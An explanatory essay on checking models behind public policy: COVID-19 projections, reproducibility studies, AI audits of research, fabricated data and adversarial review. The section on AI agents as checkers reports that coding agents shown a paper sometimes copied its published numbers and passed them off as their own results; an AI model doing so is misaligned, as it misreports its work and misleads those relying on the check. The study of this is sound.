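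Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, did the first formal reproduction for CODECHECK, a project in which reviewers rerun the code behind scientific papers. He obtained the report's main results, and Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* announced his certificate. The University of Cambridge pointed out that he had used the rebuilt program and had not reviewed the epidemiology. His check made a large calculation error less likely but, like any reproduction, could not detect a wrong R0.

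A later team did get access to the original program and reproduced Report 9 exactly on Microsoft's cloud service, but not on a Linux machine. The team did not investigate further because Imperial no longer supported that version.

### Could the model have forecast the first wave?

In October 2020, Rice and colleagues, physicists at the University of Edinburgh, compared CovidSim's results with the deaths that had occurred. They found that the model would have forecast the first wave well with an R0 of about 3.5, and that values between 3.0 and 3.5 fitted best. Infections also had to start earlier than the report had assumed.

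This result is weaker than it sounds because the Edinburgh group knew how the epidemic had gone when it chose R0. It set the simulation to produce about 15,600 deaths by 9 April, a number nobody had in March. The group also acknowledged that changing other inputs might fit the data equally well. The comparison is somewhat reassuring because it shows that the model's structure could produce an epidemic like the real one, but it doesn't show that the model could have forecast the epidemic.

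The Edinburgh paper's better-known result was already in Report 9's tables. Adding school and university closures to the best mitigation policy raised projected deaths from about 260,000 to about 360,000. In the simulation, closures protect many young people from infection for three months. When the measures end, these people are still susceptible, and a new wave starts among them and reaches the elderly just as the elderly lose their own protection.

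The logic is sound if, as the model assumes, all measures end after a few months and no vaccine arrives. In the report's suppression scenarios, closing schools reduced deaths considerably, and the finding does not imply that closures cause more deaths when a government keeps other restrictions in place. One outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre worried that people would apply the finding to the wave then spreading through universities, which was outside its scope.

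In 2021 a Dutch, British and Polish team measured how much uncertainty in CovidSim's inputs affects its output. CWI, the Dutch institute where team member Wouter Edeling is a researcher, describes the work in *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions*. The model has 940 input parameters, but many, such as those for vaccines, played no role in these simulations. The team varied 60 of the others, found the 19 that mattered most, and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two policy scenarios, using different combinations of values for those 19.

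The inputs varied by about 20% around their averages. Projected deaths varied by 61% in one scenario and 39% in the other, so the model magnified the uncertainty two- to threefold. This is the source of the often-quoted 300% figure. Half to two-thirds of the variation came from three inputs: how long people are infected before they become infectious, how much distancing reduces contacts, and how quickly people with symptoms isolate. Report 9 had projected 8,700 deaths in the stricter scenario. The average across all runs was almost double that, and a few runs projected five or six times as many.

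Even these wide ranges did not match the real death counts well. The team had kept R0 at 2.4 in one scenario and 2.6 in the other, and the simulated epidemic began too slowly in both. Much of the poor fit therefore comes from the same error the Edinburgh group had found, and varying 19 other inputs could not correct it. The team recommended that modellers give ministers a range of outcomes with probabilities. That would have helped with the suppression scenarios, where a single figure of 8,700 looked far more certain than it was, but a range based on the wrong growth rate would still have misled ministers about timing.

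### One committee, many models

Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections* describes Report 9 as one of several pieces of modelling that informed the government. Britain had a standing committee of modellers, SPI-M. Its emergency arm, SPI-M-O, drew on groups at several universities, including the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. The groups ran their own models and compared the results, and the committee passed a joint view to SAGE. SAGE then gave ministers what the UK public inquiry's report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), calls "a cross-disciplinary consensus view".

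Using several models protects against a mistake that only one group makes. It does much less about mistakes they share, for the same reason that pooling mortgage bonds did little about a nationwide fall in house prices. If *n* models have errors of equal size σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Averaging ten models cuts the typical error by 68% if their errors are independent, but by only 20% if the correlation between their errors is 0.6. In early March 2020 the British modelling groups relied on much the same data from Wuhan and the same sparse British testing, so they could all agree on a doubling time of five or six days and all be wrong.

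A consensus can also hide gaps between disciplines. Report 9 warned that its results depended "critically" on how people responded to restrictions. Yet Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, told the inquiry that its links with the government's group of behavioural scientists were "non-existent initially". According to openDemocracy's *Government’s pandemic modellers ‘weren’t given key policy information’*, he also said that the government had withheld key policy information from the modellers. Modellers who do not know which policies ministers are considering may model the wrong ones. Hallett still judged that SAGE had worked well and needed no fundamental change.

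The United States set up a more mechanical system. From April 2020, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, run from the University of Massachusetts Amherst with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams. Each team submitted its forecast as probabilities in a standard format, and the hub combined the teams' forecasts into one. At first it took the mean, but that summer it switched to the median so that a single extreme forecast would have less effect. If five teams predict 900, 1,000, 1,050, 1,100 and 4,000 deaths, the mean is 1,610 and the median is 1,050.

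The hub was useful mainly because it dated and stored every forecast, so anyone could score them later. An evaluation led by Estee Cramer, published in 2022, compared 27 models of weekly deaths and found that the combined forecast was the most consistently accurate. The combined forecast still predicted turning points poorly. Forecasts of cases were less accurate than forecasts of deaths, which follow cases by several weeks. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021 after too many real counts had fallen outside the predicted ranges.

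The American hub predicted what would probably happen over the next few weeks, while British ministers in March 2020 needed to know what would happen under policies they had not yet chosen. Nobody can score a projection for a policy that the government rejects, so the American approach is better for finding out which teams are reliable. The British approach is better for choosing a policy, provided the committee also checks its groups' short-term forecasts against new data. The United States later added a separate hub for policy scenarios.

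### The curve at the White House

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington released the most influential American model of the early pandemic on 26 March 2020, to help hospitals plan for the coming weeks. Unlike Imperial's model, which simulated infections, IHME's fitted a curve to the deaths reported so far in each state. It assumed that daily deaths would rise and fall in a bell shape, as they seemed to have done in Wuhan.

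The first version projected about 81,000 US deaths over the following four months, with a range of 38,000 to 162,000. By 8 April, the central estimate for deaths through early August had dropped to about 60,000. The United States passed 60,000 deaths before the end of April and had more than 150,000 by early August.

Much of the error came from the symmetrical curve, which forced predicted deaths to fall as fast as they rose. In most American states deaths fell more slowly, because distancing was looser than in Wuhan. The model also could not show what would happen if a state reopened, because it did not represent people who were still susceptible. In April 2020 the epidemiologists Nicholas Jewell, Joseph Lewnard and Britta Jewell warned against relying on it for these reasons. A group led by Roman Marchant compared its next-day forecasts with the deaths reported in each state. On some days,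 deaths in about 70% of states fell outside the forecast range, when only 5% should have.

White House officials showed the IHME projections at briefings in late March and early April, and President Trump repeatedly cited a total of about 60,000 deaths while urging states to reopen. It is unclear whether the model changed any decision, because Trump had wanted to reopen by Easter before the estimate fell. But the model gave an optimistic policy the appearance of scientific support, much as the debt study had for budget cuts.

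In IHME's defence, it had built the model to estimate how many beds hospitals would need, and a rough curve was better than nothing for that. It also published updated projections every few days. On 4 May it replaced the curve with a model that included transmission and raised its projection to about 134,000 US deaths. The errors were visible within weeks because the model made short-term predictions that outsiders could test.

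### The 23,000 deaths

On 20 November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Heather Hallett, published its report on the government's decisions. It concluded that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have come a week earlier. The inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* states that modelling "shows" the earlier lockdown would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48%.

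The figure came from a study by Edward Knock and others at Imperial and from Ferguson's evidence. For such an estimate, modellers first use hospital and death records to work out how fast the virus was spreading on each date. They then move the fall in transmission seven days earlier and simulate the epidemic again. This method differs from Report 9's because modellers fit the model to data from the whole first wave before using it to estimate what would have happened under different conditions.

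In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* raised two objections to the inquiry's executive summary. The summary said that modelling had "established" the reduction in deaths, which overstated what any model can show. It also attributed the reduction to the legal lockdown alone. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the calculation brought forward both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March, so 23,000 fewer deaths was the estimated effect of starting all of these measures a week earlier.

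The inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, replied on its behalf in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. He accepted that "established" was too definitive and said the inquiry had introduced stronger checks on statistics in its summaries. He added that the published study had not made the role of the voluntary measures clear, and that the inquiry's conclusion about timing rested on all its evidence.

Critics went further than the regulator. Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. UnHerd (2025) called the 48% reduction "simply not credible" and cited a review of many studies, which found that lockdowns had reduced Covid deaths by just over 3% on average.

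That 3% is an estimate of what compulsory measures added, on average, to what people were already doing. The inquiry instead compared the effects of starting the same measures, voluntary and compulsory, on two different dates. Legal orders could add little to voluntary caution even if starting both earlier would have saved many lives.

Simple arithmetic shows how starting restrictions a week earlier could have greatly reduced deaths. If infections double every five days, there are 2^(7/5) ≈ 2.6 times fewer infections a week earlier. If the rest of the wave shrinks in proportion, deaths fall by 62%, or by 80% with a three-day doubling time. This assumption is only a rough guide, since outbreaks in care homes and hospitals may not have shrunk as much, but a reduction of about half requires a doubling time of only about a week. In *The UK Covid inquiry has laid bare*, Pagel also describes a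 wider record of delayed decisions and disregarded advice, and agrees with the inquiry that the government could have prevented tens of thousands of deaths.

The critics' best argument is that the lockdown may not have started the fall in infections. Simon Wood, a statistician then at Edinburgh, reconstructed the dates of infection from death records and concluded that fatal infections had probably begun to decline before 23 March. If he is right, voluntary measures and people's own caution caused much of the fall. Acting earlier would still have saved lives, but the government might not have needed a legal order. The inquiry itself accepts that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if restrictions had come sooner, which makes its summary's description of the 23,000 deaths harder to excuse. The estimate is a reasonable rough figure for the deaths that resulted from a week's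 delay, but the evidence does not show how many of them a lockdown alone would have prevented.

### Good enough to act on?

The main conclusion of Report 9 could be right even if its estimates contained large errors. Under the best mitigation policy, demand for critical care would have been at least eight times what hospitals could supply. If the group had overestimated that demand by a factor of four, hospitals would still have needed at least twice the beds they had. An Imperial antibody survey later supported the assumed death rate, putting it at about 0.9% for England's first wave. By mid-2022, more than 200,000 UK death certificates mentioned Covid-19, despite three lockdowns and a vaccine, so a projection of several hundred thousand deaths without action was not absurd.

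The worst use of modelling came before the report. Until mid-March the government planned to control the epidemic with milder measures, timed to produce a manageable wave over the summer. That plan depended on an accurate doubling time and precise knowledge of how people would respond, and the advisers had neither. The BBC reports that Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, later said the scientists had been "wrong" to think they could control the virus so finely. A rough model would have been enough to justify strong, early action.

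Waiting for better checks would have been a poor choice in March 2020, because infections multiplied with each week of delay. A useful check had to be finished within hours. An analyst could have rerun the simulation with a three-day doubling time, or compared the latest hospital admissions with the previous week's forecast. Imperial could also have published the code years earlier, when it was a model of influenza and there was no rush.

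Report 9 gave much less support for decisions about how long to keep restrictions and which ones to choose. It left out the economic costs and the harm to education, so ministers could not properly settle those questions with it alone. It also assumed that a vaccine might take 18 months or more. Britain gave its first dose outside a trial on 8 December 2020, less than nine months after the report. Vaccination could then prevent many of the infections that suppression had postponed, or make them less deadly. None of the report's scenarios included this benefit.

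## Reproduction and robustness checks

Reproducing a published result and testing its robustness usually takes days or weeks, too long for ministers in March 2020, who needed checks that took hours. Governments have time for this with most policies, since they spend months preparing a budget or a new tax. The best evidence on what such checks find comes from academic research, where large teams have recently re-examined hundreds of studies.

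### How often checks find something

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* covers 110 articles published in 12 leading journals in 2022 and 2023. Teams tried to reproduce each article's results, then varied the analysis to test whether the results were robust. They reproduced most claims, although about a quarter of the studies had coding errors. But only 72% of the originally statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction when the teams varied the analysis. By the usual convention, an estimate is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

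Changing the definition of the outcome affected results most. Only 45% of significant estimates remained significant under a new definition of the outcome, compared with 78% under a new definition of the presumed cause, though the 45% figure is based on just 96 estimates.

Statistical significance is a poor standard for a policy, however. If a reanalysis moves the p-value from 0.04 to 0.06, the estimate fails the test even though it has hardly changed. The median effect in the reanalyses was 99% of the published one. An estimate can also halve and remain significant. In the congestion example, halving the elasticity doubles the charge, and a checker who reported only that the result was "still significant" would leave this out. The council needs to know the range of charges that reasonable analyses produce.

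The 110 articles were also easier to check than most research. All 12 journals require authors to share data and code, and most employ an editor to enforce the rule. But only about 30% of the articles came with raw data and the code that cleaned it. The teams checking the rest had to start from a cleaned file, so they could miss errors made earlier, such as a road left out when the city's traffic counts were merged.

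Teams with more coding experience found results less robust, probably because they knew better where to look. They were less likely to have picked a paper because they distrusted it, so the choice of papers does not seem to explain the difference. If teams as skilled as these had checked every article, the 72% would probably have been lower.

On average, a team spent 13 active days on its article. The standard deviation was 24 days, so a few teams must have taken far longer than the rest.

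### Access to data and code

SCORE, a research programme funded by the US defence agency DARPA, sampled papers from a much wider range of journals. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues looked for the data behind 600 papers from 2009 to 2018 and could get the authors' data for only 146. Data were available for about half the economics papers but for 5% of those in public administration, the field closest to government.

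The team tested 145 papers, including some for which it had to rebuild the dataset from original sources such as public surveys. The results depended heavily on what the checkers had to work with:

| Material available | Papers tested | Reproduced exactly | Reproduced at least roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 83 | 75% | 88% |
| Authors' data only | 22 | 43% | 73% |
| Original sources only | 40 | 11% | 38% |

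A checker who rebuilds an analysis from a written description has to guess at the steps it leaves out, and a wrong guess can cause a mismatch even when the paper is correct. The bottom row therefore does not show that most of those papers were wrong. Without the code, it is hard to tell whether the error is in the paper or in the check, which is why Herndon needed the debt study's spreadsheet.

A second SCORE team replicated claims with data not used in the original studies. According to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), 151 of 274 claims (55%) produced a significant result in the same direction as the original. Another 24 produced a significant result in the opposite direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. If a programme's estimated benefits were twice its costs and shrank in the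 same proportion, they would be 0.8 times its costs.

The replicated effects were bound to be somewhat smaller than the originals, because the team tried to replicate only positive results, and luck had inflated some of those. The success rate ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions of success. Still, a government that relies on one such study should expect the true effect to be smaller than the published one, even if the study reproduces well.

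### What data editors do

A data editor checks the files behind an article after the referees have approved it but before the journal publishes it. The American Economic Association, which publishes the *American Economic Review*, appointed its first data editor in 2018. Authors send in their data, their code and instructions for running it. The data editor's staff run the code, compare its output with the tables and figures in the article, and check that the instructions identify every data source. The authors then have to fix any problems. If the data are confidential, someone with legal access may run the code instead.

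This system has made replication files much easier to get. In the journals that Brodeur and colleagues studied, the share of papers with these files rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021. At journals that appointed a data editor during that period, much of the improvement came within a year.

Data editors do not judge whether an analysis is right, so a paper can pass their checks and later be retracted. A study retracted from the *American Economic Review* in 2023 had concluded that a French tax rise on dividends could encourage firms to accumulate capital. In *Retraction*, Matray and Boissel explain that their code reproduced every published result and had passed the journal's check. Outside researchers who examined the code found changes that the article did not mention, according to Retraction Watch's *Econ study retracted after researchers find 'undocumented alterations in the code'*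 (2023). The researchers argued that these flaws drove the main findings, while one of the study's authors said the flaws had no major effect. Rerunning the code would only repeat any mistakes in it, so somebody had to read it and compare it with the article.

Saved code and data make it possible to trace a coding error after publication. Paola Giuliano and Antonio Spilimbergo retracted a 2014 study of how growing up in a recession shapes people's beliefs. *Retraction of: Growing up in a Recession* attributes the original findings to a probable coding error, because a new analysis of very similar data did not support them. The original code and data were no longer available, so nobody can check the code for the error.

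Even a published correction may have little effect. In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023) looked at critical comments that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2020. Other researchers rarely cited the comments, and they kept citing the original articles about as often as before.

### Why government analyses rarely get this check

A journal can refuse to publish an article until the code runs, but hardly anyone can block a ministry's proposal on the same grounds. The person who checks a department's model is often a colleague working to the same deadline. Outsiders usually cannot check the model because they lack the files. Departments sometimes have good reasons to withhold files, for example when the data include tax records or rival companies' bids, but for many models they publish nothing.

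Under guidelines that the Office of Management and Budget issued in 2002, US agencies must be open enough about their data and methods for qualified outsiders to reproduce influential results. But nobody has to reproduce those results before the agency acts.

Departments also tend to release an analysis together with the decision it supports, as the US trade office did with its tariff formula. By then a minister has publicly committed to the number. Politicians also use academic research too soon. They quote working papers, which no data editor has seen, as George Osborne did with the debt study.

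Time is a weak excuse for skipping the check, since thirteen days of work is little compared with the months that go into a new tax. A department could send its files to a statistician in another department before the minister sees the result, which would also avoid most of the confidentiality problem.

### AI agents as checkers

AI agents may soon make even 13 days unnecessary. A coding agent is an AI system that can read files, run programs and fix what fails without a person directing each step. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers. In a typical task, the agent had to run a paper's code and report a particular number. Anthropic's Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right and OpenAI's Codex 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78% of the papers, and Codex for 36%.

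Much of the difference came from old or badly packaged code. Authors often leave in file paths that exist only on their own computers, or rely on software that has since changed. Claude Code repaired such problems every time, whereas Codex produced no answer in about 18% of tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

In ten of the tasks, the data or code needed for an answer were missing, and the agent was supposed to report this. Alizadeh and colleagues ran these tasks three times under each of three conditions:

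| Share of impossible tasks correctly identified | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code only | 100% | 100% |
| With the published paper | 63% | 90% |
| With the paper and an instruction to match it | 70% | 60% |

When the agents could read the paper, they sometimes copied its numbers and presented them as their own results. The instruction in the last row told them to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the published ones. This made Codex clearly worse, but Claude Code did no worse than with the paper alone, so for Claude Code, seeing the paper was enough to cause the problem. Each percentage comes from only 30 attempts, so the difference between 63% and 70% is two attempts.

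A test on another set of papers also suggests that the agents sometimes recognised a study and inferred the answer. Both agents answered every question correctly when they could see the papers' titles and authors. Without this information, Claude Code's score fell to 89% and Codex's to 76%.

A department that uses an agent should therefore give it the data and code first, without the expected result, and compare the agent's result with the expected one afterwards. The agent then needs the paper too, because a hidden change like the one in the French tax study can be found only by comparing the code with the paper's description.

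### Missed errors and false alarms

All the results in that test were known to reproduce, except in the ten impossible tasks, so it measured whether agents can run an analysis, not whether they can find mistakes in one. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested AI systems on research papers with known errors. The best systems found about 30% of the errors in early 2025 and five in six by February 2026. In July, one model found 99% of the errors in papers that contained a single one. The cost of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

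The share of errors that a checker finds is called its recall. A checker also needs high precision, meaning that most of the problems it reports are real. Suppose an agent examines 2,000 claims, of which 20 are wrong. It catches 99% of the wrong ones but also objects to 5% of the correct ones:

- real errors reported: 0.99 × 20 ≈ 20
- false alarms: 0.05 × 1,980 = 99

Five out of six reports are false, even though the agent missed almost nothing. Someone then has to go through all 119.

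In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an automated AI check on the files of 4,452 economics articles and found discrepancies in 3,460 of them (78%). A single mismatch, even in an appendix, was enough for an article to count, so this result is consistent with Brodeur and colleagues being able to reproduce 85% of claims.

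*The Economist* and Refine, a company that checks research, examined 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals in 2026. Several AI models and a human reviewer reported 4,158 issues, but only one paper in ten had a grave error (quoted in Cowen, 2026, *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*). The number of issues alone could therefore mislead a minister about how reliable the papers are.

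Some of the errors an AI audit reports are the AI's own mistakes. In November 2026, an audit based on Claude Opus 5.5 reported 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. The computer scientist Greg Durrett asked an astrophysicist to look at a few of them. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that experts could quickly tell that many were not errors. In the first on the list, the AI had objected to a claim that simulations matched observations. The astrophysicist thought the claim was perhaps generous but backed by evidence. A few examples can't show how common such false alarms are, but they do show that the total of 872 is unreliable.

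### The audit of Saez and Zucman

Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists at Berkeley, are known for research on inequality and for supporting wealth taxes. In October 2026 an anonymous author published an AI audit of 138 papers that one or both of them wrote, often with coauthors. According to the audit's website, *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined each paper separately. They recalculated the main numbers from the authors' files, went back to original sources where they could, and checked whether cited works supported the claims. A third agent then tried to refute each reported problem, dropped those it refuted, and graded the rest.

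The audit lists 2,035 problems, 147 of them serious enough to change a headline number. Apparently 69% of the papers have at least one serious problem. The economist Tyler Cowen publicised the results on his blog on 28 October, in *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, and they spread quickly.

The most damaging figure is that 97% of the major and moderate problems with a clear direction favoured the paper's conclusions, with 703 making its claim look stronger than it should and 19 making it look weaker. But the third agent graded problems by how far they undermined the paper's headline claim. A mistake that makes an effect look too small does not undermine that claim, so it would tend to get a low grade and drop out of the count. Running the same agents on work by economists who oppose wealth taxes would show how much of the 97% comes from the grading.

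One of the audited papers, a July 2026 working paper by Ben Tippet and Zucman, directly concerns a current policy proposal, a British minimum tax for households worth more than £100 million. Each household would pay the difference between 2% of its wealth and the income tax it already pays. They estimated that the tax would raise £10.41 billion in 2026.

The estimate assumes that all these households currently pay income tax equal to 0.2% of their wealth. According to the audit, the study that the paper cites for this assumes 1.2% for people worth between £100 million and £1 billion. For a household with £200 million the difference is large:

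- at 0.2%: £4.0 million − £0.4 million = £3.6 million of new tax
- at 1.2%: £4.0 million − £2.4 million = £1.6 million of new tax

With the cited study's rates, the audit puts total revenue at £8.01 billion, 23% less. If the audit is right, this is an assumption error that a person could have found by reading the cited study. It would also have been caught before adoption, since the tax is still a proposal. The audit's second major objection is to how the paper treats avoidance and emigration, and comparing sources can't settle it.

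*AI Audit Project Flags 2,035 Issues in Research* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the audit's entry on the paper records no response from the authors to the £8.01 billion figure, and that the working paper describes itself as a discussion document that has not been peer reviewed. Zucman did reply to the audit as a whole. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) quotes him as writing that other researchers had scrutinised the work for years and that its code and data were public. He also called the promotion of the audit a hit job. His defence is reasonable for older papers but hardly applies to one that had been out for three months.

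No independent expert has published a check of the audit's findings, so its rate of false alarms is unknown. The third agent can't replace such a check because it may make the same mistakes as the first two, just as the pandemic modellers shared a wrong doubling time. The anonymous author also released no code or data for the audit. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., whom Kelkar quotes, considers that reason enough to ignore it.

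Pielke is right about the totals, but he goes too far in dismissing the individual findings. Anyone can check whether the figure in the cited study is 0.2% or 1.2%, regardless of who raised the question. The totals could become useful if experts checked a random sample of the findings. If they examined 50 of the 147 serious problems and confirmed 40 as real, they would estimate a false-alarm rate of 20%, plus or minus about ten percentage points.

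### Data that nobody else can find

All these checks start from the authors' data, so they can completely fail to detect that the data are invented. Someone could make up a file of 1,000 scientists in which the half with an AI tool discover 44% more materials than the rest. Rerunning the code would give 44% every time. Robustness checks would barely change the figure, because invented data need not contain the complications that make real results fragile.

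The 44% comes from a real paper. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, in which he claimed to have followed 1,018 scientists at a large American company as it introduced an AI tool. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper, and it soon became part of the debate about AI and productivity. In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked them about the company's laboratory and how the tool worked. They could not resolve the doubts this raised and took them to the university. In May, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It did not publish the details of its review, citing student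 privacy.

On 1 December 2026, the *American Economic Review* retracted Michela Giorcelli's 2019 study of an American training programme in postwar Italy. The study had concluded that firms which sent managers to the United States made more lasting productivity gains than firms which only bought American machines. Cantoni (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, checked the archives that the study cites. He found no evidence that 1,275 managers had made the trips or that the programme covered only five provinces, and nobody could locate the records on the firms and managers. Giorcelli responded with images of documents from the 1950s, but several showed signs of digital typesetting, and the lettering in one matched a computer font.

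The journal began investigating in early 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal's investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026). Daily Bruin's *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor's article, citing evidence authenticity issues* (2026) reports that the editor had lost confidence in the article's results. By then, the article had been in print for almost eight years.

Monasterio (2026), in *Como fui enganado por Michela Giorcelli*, argues that an AI check would not have caught the problem with an article he had himself praised, because data and code can be available and reproducible without raising any warning. He compares the case to that of David Albouy, who as a doctoral student questioned a famous study of colonial institutions by going back to the original sources on settlers' deaths. Albouy found that the study had assigned 36 of its 64 countries death rates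 from other countries. Rerunning the study's code would not have raised this issue. Its authors defended their results.

Monasterio may be too pessimistic about AI, since an agent could compare a dataset with its sources if it had access to digitised archives as well as the data file. Reanalysis cannot show whether the data are genuine, so the simplest precaution for a government is to write to the supposed supplier, such as a company, an archive or a tax office, and ask it to confirm that the data exist and match the file.

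### What a machine-checked proof certifies

Some policy models rest on mathematical arguments instead of data. A proof assistant such as Lean can check these arguments. Someone writes the premises and conclusion in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows logically. This rules out mistakes in the derivation far more reliably than a human reader can.

The US tariff formula is a simple example. It follows by algebra from the premises that the pass-through and the elasticity determine how much a tariff cuts imports, and that nothing else in the economy changes. A proof assistant would accept the derivation whether it used the trade office's mistaken pass-through or the correct one. It also would not flag the premise that nothing else changes, because that is an assumption about the world.

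The program can miss two other faults. The premises may contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows from them and even a valid proof is no evidence about a real economy. The formal statement may also differ from the sentence in the policy paper, so a person who understands both has to compare them.

Proof assistants can do more to prevent calculation errors. Programmers use them to prove that a piece of code computes a stated formula. Such a proof would have failed for JPMorgan's VaR spreadsheet, which divided by the wrong number. But someone would first have had to write down the correct formula, and the proof would not have shown whether VaR was the right measure of the bank's risk.

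## Adversarial review

Neither rerunning a model's code nor checking its proofs can question its premises, and the people who chose those premises are badly placed to do it. Adversarial review gives the job to outsiders or a separate team. Governments and journals already use several procedures that resemble it:

| Procedure | Who reviews | What they see | What happens to an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
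| Journal peer review | Experts chosen by an editor, usually unpaid | The paper, sometimes the code | The authors must satisfy the editor |
| Internal quality assurance | Colleagues of the modeller | Everything | A manager decides |
| Public consultation | Anyone who replies | A description of the proposal | Officials publish a general response |
| Adversarial review | Outsiders or a separate team with a reason to find faults | Everything | The decision maker answers it before committing |

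The reviewer's independence and access to the model matter most for catching assumption errors. A colleague who shares the modeller's assumptions may not think to vary them, and someone who has read only a description of the model cannot work out how much the result depends on those assumptions.

The argument for adversarial review has four premises:

1. Reviewers get the model, with its data and code, before the decision.
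2. They are able to find faults and want to find them.
3. Decision makers have to answer what the reviewers report.
4. Somebody can tell a real fault from an objection that merely suits one side.

If all four hold, a serious error has a good chance of changing the decision. Each of them has failed in practice.

### Access: England's exam algorithm

In March 2020 the UK government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, needed another way to award A-levels, the qualifications that decide most university places. It asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. Except in small classes, its algorithm used the rankings but not the estimated grades. It took the school's results in that subject over the previous three years, adjusted them for the 2020 students' results at 16, and assigned the resulting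 grades in rank order.

Suppose 5% of a school's maths students failed in those three years, and this year's class of 20 has a similar record at 16. One of the 20, the student the teacher ranked last, then fails, even if the teacher expected a C.

Ofqual validated the method by comparing how well 11 candidate models predicted the 2019 results, and it chose the most accurate. But it had no teacher rankings for 2019, so it ranked students by the marks they had earned. Teachers cannot rank students that precisely in advance, so the test made the model look more accurate than it would be in use.

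In April, the Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for British statisticians, wrote to Ofqual about the risks and offered two experts. Writing for the society, Ashby and Witherspoon (2020) accepted that Ofqual had a hard task at short notice, and did not object to secrecy about individual schools or models still under test. But they read Ofqual's confidentiality agreement as barring the experts from commenting on the final choice of model "for some years" after the results. Civil Service World's *A-level row* gives the period as five years. The society asked for different terms and says it never got an official answer.

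Ofqual (2020) replied that the society had misread the agreement and misdescribed the correspondence. Whoever was right, two statisticians with no ties to the exam system did not get to see the model. Ofqual had good reason to protect pupils' data and to prevent leaks before results day, but neither reason justifies silence about the method after results day, when students need to know whether to trust it.

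Ofqual consulted the public on the general principles in April and received more than 12,000 responses. But minutes reported in Tes' *How Ofqual decided to keep quiet on grading algorithm* (2020) show that it later discussed the details of the final model with the exam boards and decided not to consult the public on them.

A week before the results, the Royal Statistical Society published its main objections in *Statement on grade adjustment 2020 exams in UK* (2020). It criticised the reliance on rankings and schools' past results, and pointed out that rankings are especially uncertain for students in the middle of a class. Its statisticians had therefore found the central weakness without seeing the model, but they could not quantify its effects, such as how many strong students at weak schools would lose a university place.

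Ofqual published the full method on 13 August, the same day as the results. About 39% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which tended to be generous, and private schools had more such small classes. Four days later the government abandoned the algorithm and let students keep their teacher's grade if it was higher.

Access alone might not have prevented this. Scotland dropped a similar system two days before England's results came out, but ministers in London still went ahead. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, later told MPs that the basic mistake was to believe the public would ever accept such a scheme. But a reviewer with the data could have shown ministers the problems in July, before protesters did in August. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS secures review of exam grading algorithm* reports that the statistics regulator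 agreed to examine the algorithm after the society asked it to. The regulator's 2021 review found that too few outside experts had seen the methods.

### Ability and motive: the rail franchise

In the 2012 West Coast rail competition, none of the many people with access to the model used to set the size of bidders' loans caught its errors. According to the National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012), the department asked its internal auditors to look at governance and to draw lessons after the competition, but not to examine the competition while it was running. A separate government body reviewed the project twice, but the National Audit Office observed that such reviewers often rely on the department to point out what might be wrong.

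Virgin, the losing bidder, had a much stronger motive. It complained about the process, but nobody independent in the department investigated, so it went to court. Preparing to justify the calculation to a judge led officials to find the errors that months of internal assurance had missed, and the department cancelled the competition.

Virgin could not have found the errors itself because the department never gave bidders the full model. According to the Department for Transport's inquiry, senior officials knew that sharing it would risk a challenge because of how it was built and what it assumed. That risk was a good reason to have someone check the model. In addition to the confusion of 2010 prices with cash, the inquiry's findings, quoted in ICAEW's *Lessons for the private sector*, include inconsistent elasticities that made the loans smaller still. UK Parliament's *MPs publish report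 on the West Coast franchise competition* puts the direct cost to taxpayers at £50 million or more.

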